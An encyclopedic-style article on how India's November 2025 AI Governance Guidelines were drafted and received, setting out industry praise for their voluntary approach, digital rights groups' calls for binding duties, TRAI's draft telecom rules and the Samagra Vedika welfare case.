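# Reception and criticism of India's AI Governance Guidelines

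## What the Guidelines say and how they were written

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a national policy document on artificial intelligence, on 5 November 2025. The Guidelines run to more than sixty pages and cover topics from subsidised computer chips to deepfakes, but the disputed part is short. A committee of eleven reviewed India's existing laws and judged that they could deal with many of AI's risks. It advised the government not to pass a separate AI law for now, and to rely instead on existing laws, sector regulators and voluntary measures by firms.

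The guidelines are recommendations and bind neither firms nor the government. Sharma (2025), in *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled*, described them as a report that the committee submitted to the ministry, and the Press Information Bureau's official announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), calls them a "foundational reference". Where the committee tells companies to obey Indian law, the duty comes from that law. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, said that it had deliberately avoided the word "regulation". According to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), he did not want people to see "something that throttles AI adoption in India".

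### From the advisory group to publication

Two committees worked on the guidelines over two years. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, with a subcommittee on AI governance headed by Ravindran. Sources disagree about which body was set up on 9 November 2023. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US-India business forum, gives that date for the advisory group, while the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian digital rights research organisation, gives it for the subcommittee. A year later the subcommittee had a draft, but Carnegie India (2024) noted that it was still unpublished.

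MeitY opened the draft report for public comment on 6 January 2025. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* gave the first deadline as 27 January, but the ministry must have extended it, because IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, lists 27 February. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions. The Guidelines attribute them to government bodies, academic institutions, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals, but don't break down what each group asked for, so readers can't tell from the final text whose comments prevailed.

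In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second committee, also chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final version. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT, had served with him on the subcommittee. The other members from outside the ministries were Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal; Amlan Mohanty, a non-resident fellow at NITI Aayog; and Kalika Bali, whom the annex lists as an adviser to IndiaAI and the Press Information Bureau lists as a researcher at Microsoft Research India. The membership list includes no digital rights group, and the remaining five members were officials: three from MeitY, one from the telecommunications department and one from IndiaAI.

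Several members recommended ideas they had already developed elsewhere. The endnotes to the passages on voluntary measures, incident reporting and techno-legal tools cite work by Mohanty, Ravindran, Matthan, the telecommunications official Avinash Agarwal, and iSPIRT. This is common when a government picks experts, but it means that much of the cited support for these proposals comes from the people who made them.

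Some later pages wrongly date the release to 2026. One source of the mistake is a government backgrounder of 15 February 2026, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which describes the Guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", the international meeting in New Delhi that month. The text had already been public for three months.

### The provisions in dispute

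The Guidelines open with seven principles, or sutras: Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. The main sentence of the third reads, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." A committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had published the principles for the financial sector in August 2025, and the drafting committee adapted them for every sector.

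Taken literally, the sutra applies only when two policies are equally good in every other respect, and it then favours the one that lets the innovation go ahead. It doesn't settle the ordinary case, in which the more permissive policy is also the riskier one, and in the sentences before it the committee asks innovators to reduce potential harm. But the sutra's title omits the condition, and elsewhere the committee names growth, inclusion, resilience and competitiveness as "the primary goal at this stage", so a regulator in doubt would have reason to favour the more permissive policy.

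The committee qualified its finding on legislation, writing that "at this stage" a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". At the launch, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, called this a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*. LexisNexis reported that he also said the government would act swiftly if a law became urgent.

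An annex supports the finding by matching harms to statutes. Deepfake impersonation falls under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code of 2023, false claims about an AI product fall under consumer law, and discrimination by hiring software falls under four acts on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste atrocities. The committee pointed to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act for personal data in AI training, but said the act was not yet in force because the implementing rules were still in draft.

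The committee saw gaps in existing laws and called for an "urgent" review. For example, AI that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus and so enable unlawful sex selection. The Information Technology Act gives "intermediaries", a broad category that includes cyber cafes, immunity for content that other people post. That immunity probably does not cover many systems that generate content themselves. The committee therefore advised amending several existing laws but not passing a new one yet.

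**Voluntary measures.** These are industry codes, technical standards, pledges and self-certifications, which the committee defined partly by their "lack of legal enforceability or punitive action". To get firms to adopt them it proposed incentives:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal immunity;
- government certification, ratings or endorsement;
- toolkits and technical help;
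- venture capital directed to firms that innovate responsibly.

Pressure would come from transparency reports, audits and parliamentary hearings, and from competitors and civil society groups that report violations. As the industry matures, regulators may turn some of the measures into baseline requirements.

After describing voluntary compliance as a first step that binding enforcement may have to follow, the committee wrote that "MeitY may publish a schedule to ensure compliance with these measures", and ended the sentence with "in the next 9-12 months". In *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), the law firm AZB & Partners writes that the ministry "will follow up with a compliance schedule" in that period, but the committee wrote "may". It is also unclear whether the 9 to 12 months apply to publishing the schedule or complying with it, and what a compliance schedule would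 mean for optional measures. The safest reading is that the committee left the ministry free to decide whether to publish a schedule. If the period applies to publication, it ended in early November 2026.

The committee favoured graded liability, under which an actor's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and whether it took due care. A company that builds a model, a hospital that deploys it and a doctor who uses it would then be responsible for different things. The Guidelines contain no formula for dividing damages and no standard of due care. On first offences, the committee noted the Reserve Bank panel's "tolerant" stance towards one-off errors in finance, then added that the rule of law is "paramount". AZB & Partners see this as a departure from the panel's approach, but it is at most a partial one, since the committee left enforcement strategy to each regulator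 and asked all of them to allow room for responsible innovation.

**Incidents.** A national database would collect reports of harm from AI, drawing on smaller databases kept by sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies. Organisations would report in confidence and "without the threat of penalties", so that policymakers learn what goes wrong and how often. Complaints from people seeking redress would go through a separate channel. The committee did not explain whether a regulator could use a report as evidence against the firm that filed it. Existing reporting duties would still apply. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, already requires reports of cybersecurity incidents within six hours, including those in AI systems built into cloud platforms or critical infrastructure. CeRAI's *AI Incident Reporting*, from Ravindran's research centre at IIT Madras, proposes a similar federated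 database but puts an independent ombudsman in charge of it, which the Guidelines do not.

The Guidelines advise regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves the objective. Regulators are told to avoid "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions, etc." unless "deemed necessary". The committee left the choice of instrument to the appropriate regulator, so a central bank or medical regulator could still impose licensing within its existing powers.

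Some of the wording is firmer. The summary lists of recommendations propose that the government "mandate" grievance procedures and "require" human oversight against loss of control over AI systems, especially in sensitive sectors. These duties would become binding only if someone with legal authority enacted them.

### Institutions and the action plan

The committee proposed two new bodies and a larger role for an existing one. The AI Governance Group (AIGG), chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across ministries, study gaps in the law and issue guidelines on accountability. The committee wanted a "small" group, yet its illustrative member list includes fourteen institutions: five ministries and departments, seven regulators and similar bodies, NITI Aayog and the adviser's own office. MeitY would appoint a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to brief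 the group on AI capabilities, risks and foreign policy. Its members would come from research, engineering, law, public administration and national security.

The third body, the IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI), already existed. It would test systems, draft standards, assess risks and write guidance on how current law applies to AI, but it would have no enforcement powers. Enforcement stays with bodies such as the Reserve Bank in finance, an arrangement critics have questioned.

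The government did not follow this plan exactly. On 13 April 2026 MeitY announced an AI Governance and Economic Group. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, and the Principal Scientific Adviser is an ordinary member, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Regulators keep their own domains, according to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. The expert committee followed within days, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Tech Observer lists MeitY's Secretary as the committee's chair, and its members as including three industry bodies and two academics, one of whom is Ravindran.

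The action plan has three stages and no dates. The short-term stage includes the creation of these bodies, an India-specific framework for classifying risk, a review of gaps in the law, voluntary commitments, "clear liability regimes" and groundwork for the incident database. In the medium term, the government would publish common standards, open the database, pilot sandboxes in high-risk domains and amend laws where necessary. The long-term stage includes new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities". The committee expected legislation at some point, but it named no event or threshold that would prompt it.

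### What changed from the draft

Readers disagreed about how much the final text had changed. AZB & Partners saw mostly continuity, including in the incident database, the whole-of-government approach and the use of voluntary and technical tools. The press report that LexisNexis carried called the Guidelines a "significantly changed revision" that scaled back the earlier emphasis on minimising risk. Both descriptions hold, because most of the mechanisms survived while the stated purpose shifted. The subcommittee had concluded that regulation should aim to minimise the risk of harm, according to the headline of Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines*. It had also drawn largely on the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*.

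The fullest account of the draft's contents is by two lawyers, Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*. The main differences are these:

| | Draft report, January 2025 | Guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Eight, including "privacy and security" and "do not harm" | Seven sutras, none devoted to privacy |
| Coordinating body | Officials together with experts from industry and academia | Government bodies and regulators, with outside experts in a separate advisory committee |
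| Technical support | A secretariat inside MeitY | TPEC and AISI |
| Legislation | A sub-group to work on the proposed Digital India Act, a successor to the Information Technology Act | Amendments to existing laws, with new laws in the long term |
| Extra commitments | For highly capable or widely deployed systems | For high-risk uses in sectors such as health and finance |
| Definition of AI | Left for later | In the glossary |
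| Other countries' rules | No discussion | An annex on thirteen jurisdictions |
| Small firms | Needs not addressed | Tax rebates, loans and subsidised chips |

The last two rows address complaints Rishikaa and Singh had made about the draft. They had also pointed out that the draft did not raise the possibility of an independent regulator, and the final text does not propose one either.

Sood still told the launch audience that the framework's guiding principle was "Do No Harm", according to the Press Information Bureau, although that phrase was in the draft's principles and is in none of the seven sutras. The change to the extra commitments is less visible but probably matters more. The draft would have applied voluntary baseline commitments to a very capable general-purpose model wherever people used it. In the final version, the additional safeguards depend on the application, in line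 with the committee's general preference for governing uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

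## The case for a voluntary, flexible framework

Supporters of the Guidelines share the committee's preference for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They also argue that AI changes faster than Parliament can legislate, that existing laws cover many of the harms, that sector regulators know their industries, and that new compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms.

India's data protection law suggests that legislation can be too slow to keep up with AI. Parliament passed the act in August 2023, and it was still not in force when the committee published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* more than two years later. By then, the committee noted, people were already asking whether the act's limits on collecting and reusing data were compatible with how AI systems work. A detailed AI statute drafted in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots, but the committee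 thought that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and can coordinate with each other, might require a rethink of current governance.

Ministries can change the rules under an existing act much faster. MeitY published draft rules on labelling AI-generated media on 22 October 2025, and they took effect on 20 February 2026, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). This may be the best example supporters have, but the rules are compulsory, and a platform that ignores them can lose its immunity for what users post. The example supports amending existing law, which the committee also recommended, but it is weak evidence for voluntary measures.

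One argument for relying on existing regulators rather than a new AI authority is that they have expertise in their sectors. A central bank already knows how loans go wrong and a medical regulator knows the harm a missed diagnosis can do, while a new authority would have to learn both. But sector regulators may not know much about AI. The committee wrote that officials and regulators "often do not have the technical grounding" to manage AI's risks or oversee its use, and it recommended training them.

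Testing, paperwork and legal advice take a larger share of a small firm's revenue because their cost doesn't shrink in proportion to the firm's size. In *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, the journalist Murali Krishnan (2025) quoted two founders who made versions of this argument to the German broadcaster DW. Yash Shah of Momentum91, a custom software company, said that a Bengaluru start-up could deploy an AI system for loan decisions faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory risk classification. Paul Emmanuel, whose company Two Minute Reports makes AI reporting tools for marketers, compared the present to the dial-up era of the internet and said it was no time for roadblocks. Both men's companies would pay for compliance, and the article gives no cost figures. Parliament could also exempt small firms from a law, so the argument is more about how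 to design a law than whether to have one.

### What industry praised

Nasscom, the trade association of India's IT industry, welcomed the Guidelines two days after their release. According to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025), Nasscom approved of a structure that coordinates policy without an over-centralised regulator and leaves enforcement to sector regulators. It also wanted the government to learn from actual incidents rather than regulate hypothetical harms. Nasscom says it had asked the government to rely on existing statutes, identify real gaps and make targeted amendments before considering a horizontal law, which would cover AI in every sector.

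Nasscom called the committee's sentence on legislation a "near-verbatim reflection of our position". The match is close, but Nasscom's quotation of the sentence omits the words "given the current assessment of risks". Those words mean that a new risk assessment is enough to reopen the question of legislation.

*AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (The Week, 2025) reported that, in the same statement, Nasscom described the Guidelines as putting into operation a model that industry had "consistently proposed". Nasscom may have persuaded the committee or simply agreed with it. Critics could quote that line as easily as supporters. Nasscom speaks for companies that would have to carry out any new duties, so its approval is good evidence that the framework suits them but weak evidence that it protects anyone else.

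By June 2026 Nasscom was saying that the next phase of AI governance "must be rooted in practical implementation", according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). It held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi with the B-Tech Project of the UN human rights office, where participants discussed audits, impact assessments and accessible complaint procedures. The UN project wanted companies to check for human rights risks throughout the life of an AI system, while Nasscom wanted frameworks that are "workable on the ground". Neither called for binding rules in the published remarks.

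IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) reported that Sandip Patel, IBM's managing director for India and South Asia, called India's approach very smart and expected it to continue for a while. He spoke in October 2026, when the government was already planning a consultation paper on AI regulation. IBM sells AI governance software, and Patel said in the same interview that the Indian IT company Infosys had replaced its own tool with IBM's and now also used it for clients. IBM therefore has a commercial interest in both light rules, which save it money as a developer, and strict ones, which would give its customers more reason to buy the software.

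### A drafter's defence and an awkward ally

Rahul Matthan, the Trilegal partner on the drafting committee, defended its work in the newspaper Mint a week after publication. In *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, Matthan (2025) stressed that the government must still decide what to do with the recommendations. He wrote that the committee had unanimously adopted the Reserve Bank panel's seven principles, and he was glad that their "pro-innovation tilt" had become the hallmark of Indian AI governance. "Tilt" is franker than the committee's preferred word, "balanced". The unanimity carries less weight because the committee included no digital rights groups. Matthan had also sat on the Reserve Bank panel, so he was defending principles he had helped to write.

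The Internet Governance Project, an academic group in the United States, argued in comments on the draft report that "AI" is a marketing term for many kinds of software with little in common, and that machine learning has been in use for thirty years. On this view, an AI law would have no single thing to regulate. Sex discrimination is already illegal in India, for example, so a victim can challenge it under existing law when software causes it. The group expected contracts to settle many questions of liability, as licences for training data already do. It also asked the government to give innovation and competition more weight alongside preventing harm, and the final text did move towards innovation.

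The group's argument only partly supports voluntary measures, because it also supports strong sector regulation that is compulsory where the stakes are high. The group wrote that "a generic self-regulatory approach to 'AI' will not work" because obligations should depend on the application and the sector. It suggested that diagnostic software might need the kind of review that prescription drugs get, and that aircraft navigation software should meet aviation rules. It also warned that voluntary measures are limited by industry's willingness and ability to comply, and doubted that techno-legal tools such as watermarks could deal with bias or misuse.

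Relying on contracts also leaves a gap. A hospital and a software vendor can negotiate who pays for a wrong diagnosis, but the patient has no part in that negotiation.

### A path between Europe and the United States

Several commentators placed India between the EU's detailed AI Act and the patchwork of rules in the United States. In *India's New AI Guidelines*, Bhattacharjee described a "third path" that could be transformative for developing economies, though he thought its success would depend heavily on implementation. Shah told DW that the EU's approach is like airport security, while India's is like metro security, "efficient, situational, and designed to keep people moving". The comparison is slightly flawed, since the Delhi metro scans every passenger's bag.

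Describing India's guidelines as a middle path between the EU and the United States is accurate about their tone but less accurate about the law. There is no midpoint between having a general AI statute and not having one, and in November 2025 the EU had one while India and the United States did not.

Murali Krishnan also interviewed people with doubts. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, said that the Guidelines do not explain how India would reach its goals, such as better access to public data, whose quality remains poor. She also said they do not address job losses, psychological and environmental harms, or market concentration. She overstated the case on the environment and market concentration. Under the seventh sutra, developers should be environmentally responsible, and MeitY's secretary complained in the foreword that a few global players control computing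 power, data and models. These mentions are brief, though, and her point about implementation is the same as Bhattacharjee's. The cyber law specialist Pawan Duggal supported the aim of spreading AI but wanted a dedicated law, because firms face no consequences for ignoring the Guidelines.

### The March 2024 advisory

Indian companies had a recent reason to value light regulation. On 1 March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory that told platforms to obtain government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to users in India. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could have covered all of them. Industry objected, and on 15 March the ministry issued a revised advisory without the permission requirement. According to AZB & Partners' summary, the new version advised platforms to prevent bias, warn users that AI output may be wrong and label potential deepfakes.

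The episode showed start-ups how quickly an official could require approval for their products. But MeitY did this through an advisory, without a new statute, and a law specifying which models need approval, and on what test, would have been more predictable. The episode is therefore evidence against improvised licensing, which can happen with or without an AI law.

Draft rules that MeitY published on 30 March 2026 would require online intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories or risk losing their immunity for users' content. The ministry would have to put each advisory in writing and state its legal basis and scope. The rules were still a draft on 1 July 2026. If they take effect, another advisory like the one of March 2024 could have serious legal consequences for platforms, even though India would still have no AI law.

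### Copyright divides business

Companies that support light regulation disagree about who should pay for training data. AI developers want to train models on large collections of published work without a licence from each owner, while publishers and other rights holders want control or payment. India's Copyright Act allows "fair dealing" for private and personal use, including research. The committee concluded that this exception does not extend to commercial or institutional research and so may not cover much AI training.

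The committee suggested an approach that "enables Text and Data Mining", the automated analysis of large bodies of work, with provisions to protect copyright holders. It did not say whether that protection would mean payment, a right to opt out or something else. Although the committee advised against a new AI law, it was willing to change existing copyright law to benefit developers. For publishers this is not light-touch regulation, because a copyright exception takes away their right to refuse.

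The leading court case began in November 2024, when the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court. ANI alleges that OpenAI copied its material for training without permission, and that ChatGPT produces near-copies of its reports and attributes false statements to it. It seeks 20 million rupees in damages and an order barring OpenAI from storing or reproducing its work. OpenAI replies that copyright protects expression, not facts, that it transformed what it collected, and that ANI has shown no specific infringement. It also disputes the court's jurisdiction because its servers are abroad. The case was still pending in July 2026.

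Eighteen months after it began, the government's copyright review had not settled whether AI developers may train on Indian works without a licence. The industry department set up a copyright committee in April 2025, which finished its first working paper that December. The committee promised a second paper within two months but had not prepared one by 4 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The review follows the method Nasscom recommended, in which the government reviews an existing statute and then makes a targeted amendment.

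### Whether sector regulators act

A framework that leaves enforcement to sector regulators depends on those regulators acting. The securities regulator, SEBI, did so before the Guidelines existed. Its February 2025 rules, which are in force, make the firms it regulates liable to investors for the consequences of AI output they rely on, whether they built the system or bought it. The AI documents that AZB & Partners list from the competition authority, the Reserve Bank and CERT-In are all guidance or advice.

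The clearest test of the Guidelines since their publication comes from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, urged operators to test models before deployment, log their decisions and keep human oversight of high-impact systems. On 30 October TRAI published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services, which are meant to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the national Guidelines in the sector, according to the official statement in Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

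The draft is demanding. EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each operator would have to do:

- adopt an AI policy, approved by its board, that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk;
- have a designated officer approve every system before use, after validation and an impact assessment;
- set up an AI safety committee under a senior executive;
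- record and investigate all AI incidents, and report the critical and high-severity ones to TRAI.

*TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) explains that an AI system that manages network traffic could count as high-risk, while a chatbot for routine queries might rank lower. Operators would also be directly answerable for AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). These proposals go well beyond the voluntary codes and penalty-free incident reports the committee had in mind.

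Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* notes that, despite its headline, TRAI's draft proposals are not yet binding and that TRAI has not defined the severity levels or the reporting deadlines. Comments were due by 27 November 2026, and TRAI set no date for a final decision. It also did not estimate compliance costs, which small operators would want to know first.

Even the final version may lack legal force. TRAI (2026) lists the text as "draft Guidelines", but between 2 and 9 November it issued four regulations on complaints and connections between networks. Its draft complaint-handling rules from earlier in the year proposed fines of up to 5 million rupees, according to Metro Vaartha's *trai proposes fine up to rs 50 lakh on telcos*. Neither EconoTimes nor Free Press Journal mentions a fine for breaking the AI guidelines. Operators may well comply voluntarily,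 since they have to deal with TRAI on many other matters.

In July 2023, TRAI, the regulator now applying the Guidelines to telecoms, recommended a statutory AI authority for all sectors and legally binding duties for high-risk uses (TRAI, 2023). Nasscom was pleased that the committee avoided a central authority of this kind.

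## The case for binding duties and independent oversight

Digital rights groups were closer to TRAI's 2023 position than to Nasscom's. They doubted that companies or government departments would limit their own use of AI unless the law required it, and wanted people outside industry and the ministry to be able to check whether they did.

### What the groups asked for

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025), an Indian digital rights organisation, made the broadest demands on the draft report. It wanted legislation requiring external audits and algorithmic impact assessments, which examine whom a system could harm. It also wanted stricter treatment of AI in policing and welfare than of simple chatbots. It complained that MeitY at first allowed only 20 days for consultation, took comments only through an online form and issued the documents only in English. IFF asked the ministry to publish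 every submission.

The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS) worried that the draft's proposal to bring industry experts into a secretariat inside MeitY could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. It suggested a cap on industry members, full disclosure of affiliations and seats for civil society. It also wanted risk assessments before deployment, because an incident database records harm only after it happens.

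Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, supported the draft's principles but wanted AI disclosures to be mandatory for government bodies. It asked MeitY not to impose traceability, which means tracking who sent content to whom, on end-to-end encrypted platforms, because complying would mean giving up the privacy their users rely on. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, pointed to the EU AI Act's rule that anyone who deploys a system to make deepfakes must disclose it.

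| Request | Made by | The final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | IFF | Recommends a risk framework but sets no categories |
| Independent audits | IFF, CIS | Lists third-party audits as a voluntary measure |
| Human oversight | CIS | Recommends it at critical decision points, "where appropriate" |
| Civil society seats, cap on industry members | CIS | Neither |
| Incident database open to researchers and civil society | CIS | Confidential reporting, no promise of open access |
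| Mandatory disclosure by government bodies | Access Now | None |
| No traceability on encrypted platforms | Access Now | Mentions privacy risks but makes no exemption |
| Disclosure duty for deepfakes | IT for Change | Asks the AIGG to study the issue |

The committee accepted several of these ideas as advice but made almost none of them binding. CIS had commended the subcommittee's draft for extending transparency to government, with law enforcement as an example, but the final text has no equivalent passage and is weaker on this point.

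The committee expected civil society groups to report firms that break their voluntary commitments. But it also said firms should share transparency reports confidentially with regulators if the reports contain sensitive or proprietary information, so outside groups might never see the evidence they would need.

### Rights and the state's own use of AI

In its response to the final text, republished in The Wire as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, IFF described the Guidelines as an industrial strategy "more complete than the rights framework that should accompany it". IFF wanted AI governance to rest on Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the Constitution, which protect equality, free expression, and life and personal liberty. Unlike a sutra such as "People First", these rights are enforceable against the state in court.

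IFF is right that the *India AI Governance Guidelines* say little about rights. They mention constitutional provisions in a list of the laws the committee reviewed, and human rights violations in a definition borrowed from the OECD. The Constitution still applies whether or not the committee cites it, but the omission could affect what officials look for. A department that follows the Guidelines closely would assess fairness and safety without asking whether its system was constitutional.

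The stronger part of IFF's critique is about the state's own use of AI. The Guidelines ask everyone who deploys AI to offer a complaints procedure but add no special duties for police forces or welfare departments. IFF wanted public registers of the algorithms those bodies use, a right to a human alternative for essential services, and an ombudsman or tribunal for algorithmic harm. It argued that voluntary transparency is especially weak in India because the data protection act has narrowed the Right to Information Act, the country's freedom-of-information law. Digi Yatra, a facial recognition system for airport passengers, falls outside that law because a private non-profit runs it.

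IFF also objected that the new bodies would sit within "MeitY's administrative orbit", with no statutory independence and no clear power to stop a harmful deployment. MeitY would appoint the TPEC, and the AISI belongs to the ministry's IndiaAI Mission, but the description was inaccurate for the AIGG when IFF wrote it. The proposed group was inter-ministerial, and its chair, the Principal Scientific Adviser, does not work for MeitY. IFF was right that all three bodies lack statutory independence and a clear power to stop a harmful deployment. Being inter-ministerial does not make the AIGG independent of the government, and its members run ministries that use AI themselves.

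The Guidelines' passage about turning voluntary measures into requirements gives no date, and even the compliance schedule was optional. IFF misread the sentence about the next 9 to 12 months as describing a trial period, after which MeitY would consider making some measures mandatory if voluntary ones had failed. This mistake makes the Guidelines sound stricter than they are, so correcting it helps IFF's case.

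IFF welcomed the new institutions as a way to build expertise in government, and the guidelines' repeated recognition that AI can cause harm. It also preferred the final wording on certifying content to the draft's, which it had read as a call to mark AI-generated content with people's identities.

The government rejected the charge of permissiveness in December 2025, when the Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". A non-binding document can't disallow anything, so the statement is true only where a regulator uses powers it already has. Amlan Mohanty, a lead author, told DW more plainly that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures".

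### Liability and the limits of voluntary commitments

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, called the Guidelines "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. In Sinha's view, the committee blamed weak enforcement of existing laws but proposed nothing substantial to strengthen it. Sinha also thought the committee was specific only about deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and gave facial recognition in public services "a wide berth".

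The criticism is a little unfair on accountability, which has its own chapter of proposals, but it is fair on liability. The committee endorsed a graded system and then recommended that others work out who is responsible for what. A job applicant rejected by faulty software can't learn from the Guidelines whether to pursue the employer or the developer.

Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, was more willing to give voluntary commitments a chance. Shefali Malhotra, a researcher at Digital Futures Lab, thought they might succeed under five conditions:

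- a competitive market, so that customers can leave a company that behaves badly;
- innovation that serves social goals ahead of speed and scale, with more openness about how the government spends its AI money;
- risk assessment that also covers lost jobs, environmental damage and the loss of democratic oversight, with mandatory and public incident reports;
- disclosure requirements backed by independent audits;
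- redress for people whom AI has harmed.

India doesn't meet the first condition. Malhotra cited a Competition Commission of India market study that found a few large companies dominate several levels of the AI industry. The third and fourth conditions would probably need legislation, since a voluntary scheme can't make incident reports mandatory. Her list therefore comes close to arguing for binding rules, because it suggests that companies' promises may have some value once the law requires them to disclose what they do.

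She overstated her case on redress when she wrote that the Guidelines leave complaints procedures entirely to the companies that deploy AI. The committee asked for procedures that are visible, multilingual and reasonably quick, and one of its recommendations is to "mandate" them. But it didn't say what remedy a complainant should get or who would hear an appeal, and the recommendation isn't binding.

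Malhotra's Indian examples of failed self-regulation are corruption at the Medical Council of India, which regulated doctors until the government abolished it, and the Satyam and Nirav Modi scandals. Satyam was an IT company that falsified its accounts, and Modi is a jeweller accused of defrauding a state-owned bank. None of these is a clear example of voluntary regulation, because the Medical Council had statutory powers, and company and banking law bound Satyam and the bank. Regulation failed because the people who should have caught the wrongdoing were too close to it. The examples are better evidence for independent oversight than for binding duties, which existed in all three cases and didn't prevent the scandals.

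Her evidence from AI itself is more direct. In 2024 MIT Technology Review assessed AI companies' pledges to the White House. It found progress on technical matters such as watermarks and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), but little on consumer protection or the use of personal data without consent.

### Samagra Vedika

The state of Telangana used a computer platform called Samagra Vedika to help decide which families could receive subsidised food. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) recounts the case of a widow in Hyderabad, which Al Jazeera reported in 2024. The system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a man with a similar name who owned a car. Officials accepted the match, and her family lost its subsidised rice. Thousands of other families lost their rations and had to prove they were poor enough to qualify before they could get them back.

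If the Guidelines had existed and Telangana had followed all of them, the state would have tested the system for unfair results, which might have revealed that it confused people with similar names. A person would have reviewed important decisions before they caused harm. The widow could have complained in her own language, and the state could have reported the error confidentially to the national database.

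This would have helped, but officials were already involved, and they accepted the system's output without checking it. A department could add human review, as the Guidelines advise, and still get the same result.

Telangana could also have ignored all of this advice without penalty. The committee relied on sector regulators for enforcement, and its illustrative list covers finance, insurance, telecoms and health but not food or welfare. It discussed state governments as bodies that should increase AI adoption, not as users of AI who might harm someone. The annex that matches harms to existing laws covers discriminatory hiring software but not software that wrongly cuts off a public benefit.

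If the law had required Telangana to give the widow notice and a reason, she could have replied, before her rice stopped, that her husband had never owned a car. A duty to keep supplying her until an official had checked would have put the cost of the delay on the state. If the official also got it wrong, she could have challenged the decision through an independent appeal.

Under those legal duties, some ineligible families would receive food for longer, and the state would need staff to check thousands of cases. The duties also would not make the matching software more accurate.

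Pattanaik probably overstates the case in writing that no law required an official to review the decision. Indian courts generally expect the state to hear people before it takes away a benefit, and the National Food Security Act of 2013 provides for officers and state commissions to handle complaints. But nothing required an automatic review before the family lost its food. Parliament could close that gap by amending welfare law, without passing a general AI act.

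Pattanaik wants an AI act that holds the state to the same standard as business. He argues that almost all of India's existing AI rules target platforms and private companies. Most of them come from a single ministry without a vote in Parliament, which makes them easy to issue and reverse.

Existing law works better for people who can afford to use it. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court barred the unauthorised use of AI to copy the film star Allu Arjun's voice and image. The same month, the Bombay High Court indicated that it would order the removal of deepfakes of another actor, Kartik Aaryan, according to IAPP. These cases support the committee's view that existing law can deal with deepfakes, but a family that has just lost its rice is much less likely than a film star to hire a lawyer.

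### What the government has built since

Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* still describes the body that replaced the AIGG as inter-ministerial, but MeitY's leaders hold its main posts. The IT minister is chair, his deputy is vice-chair, and MeitY's secretary, who also heads the TPEC, is convenor, according to Marketing Mind. IFF's remark about MeitY's orbit was wrong about the proposal, but it is much more accurate about the body the government created.

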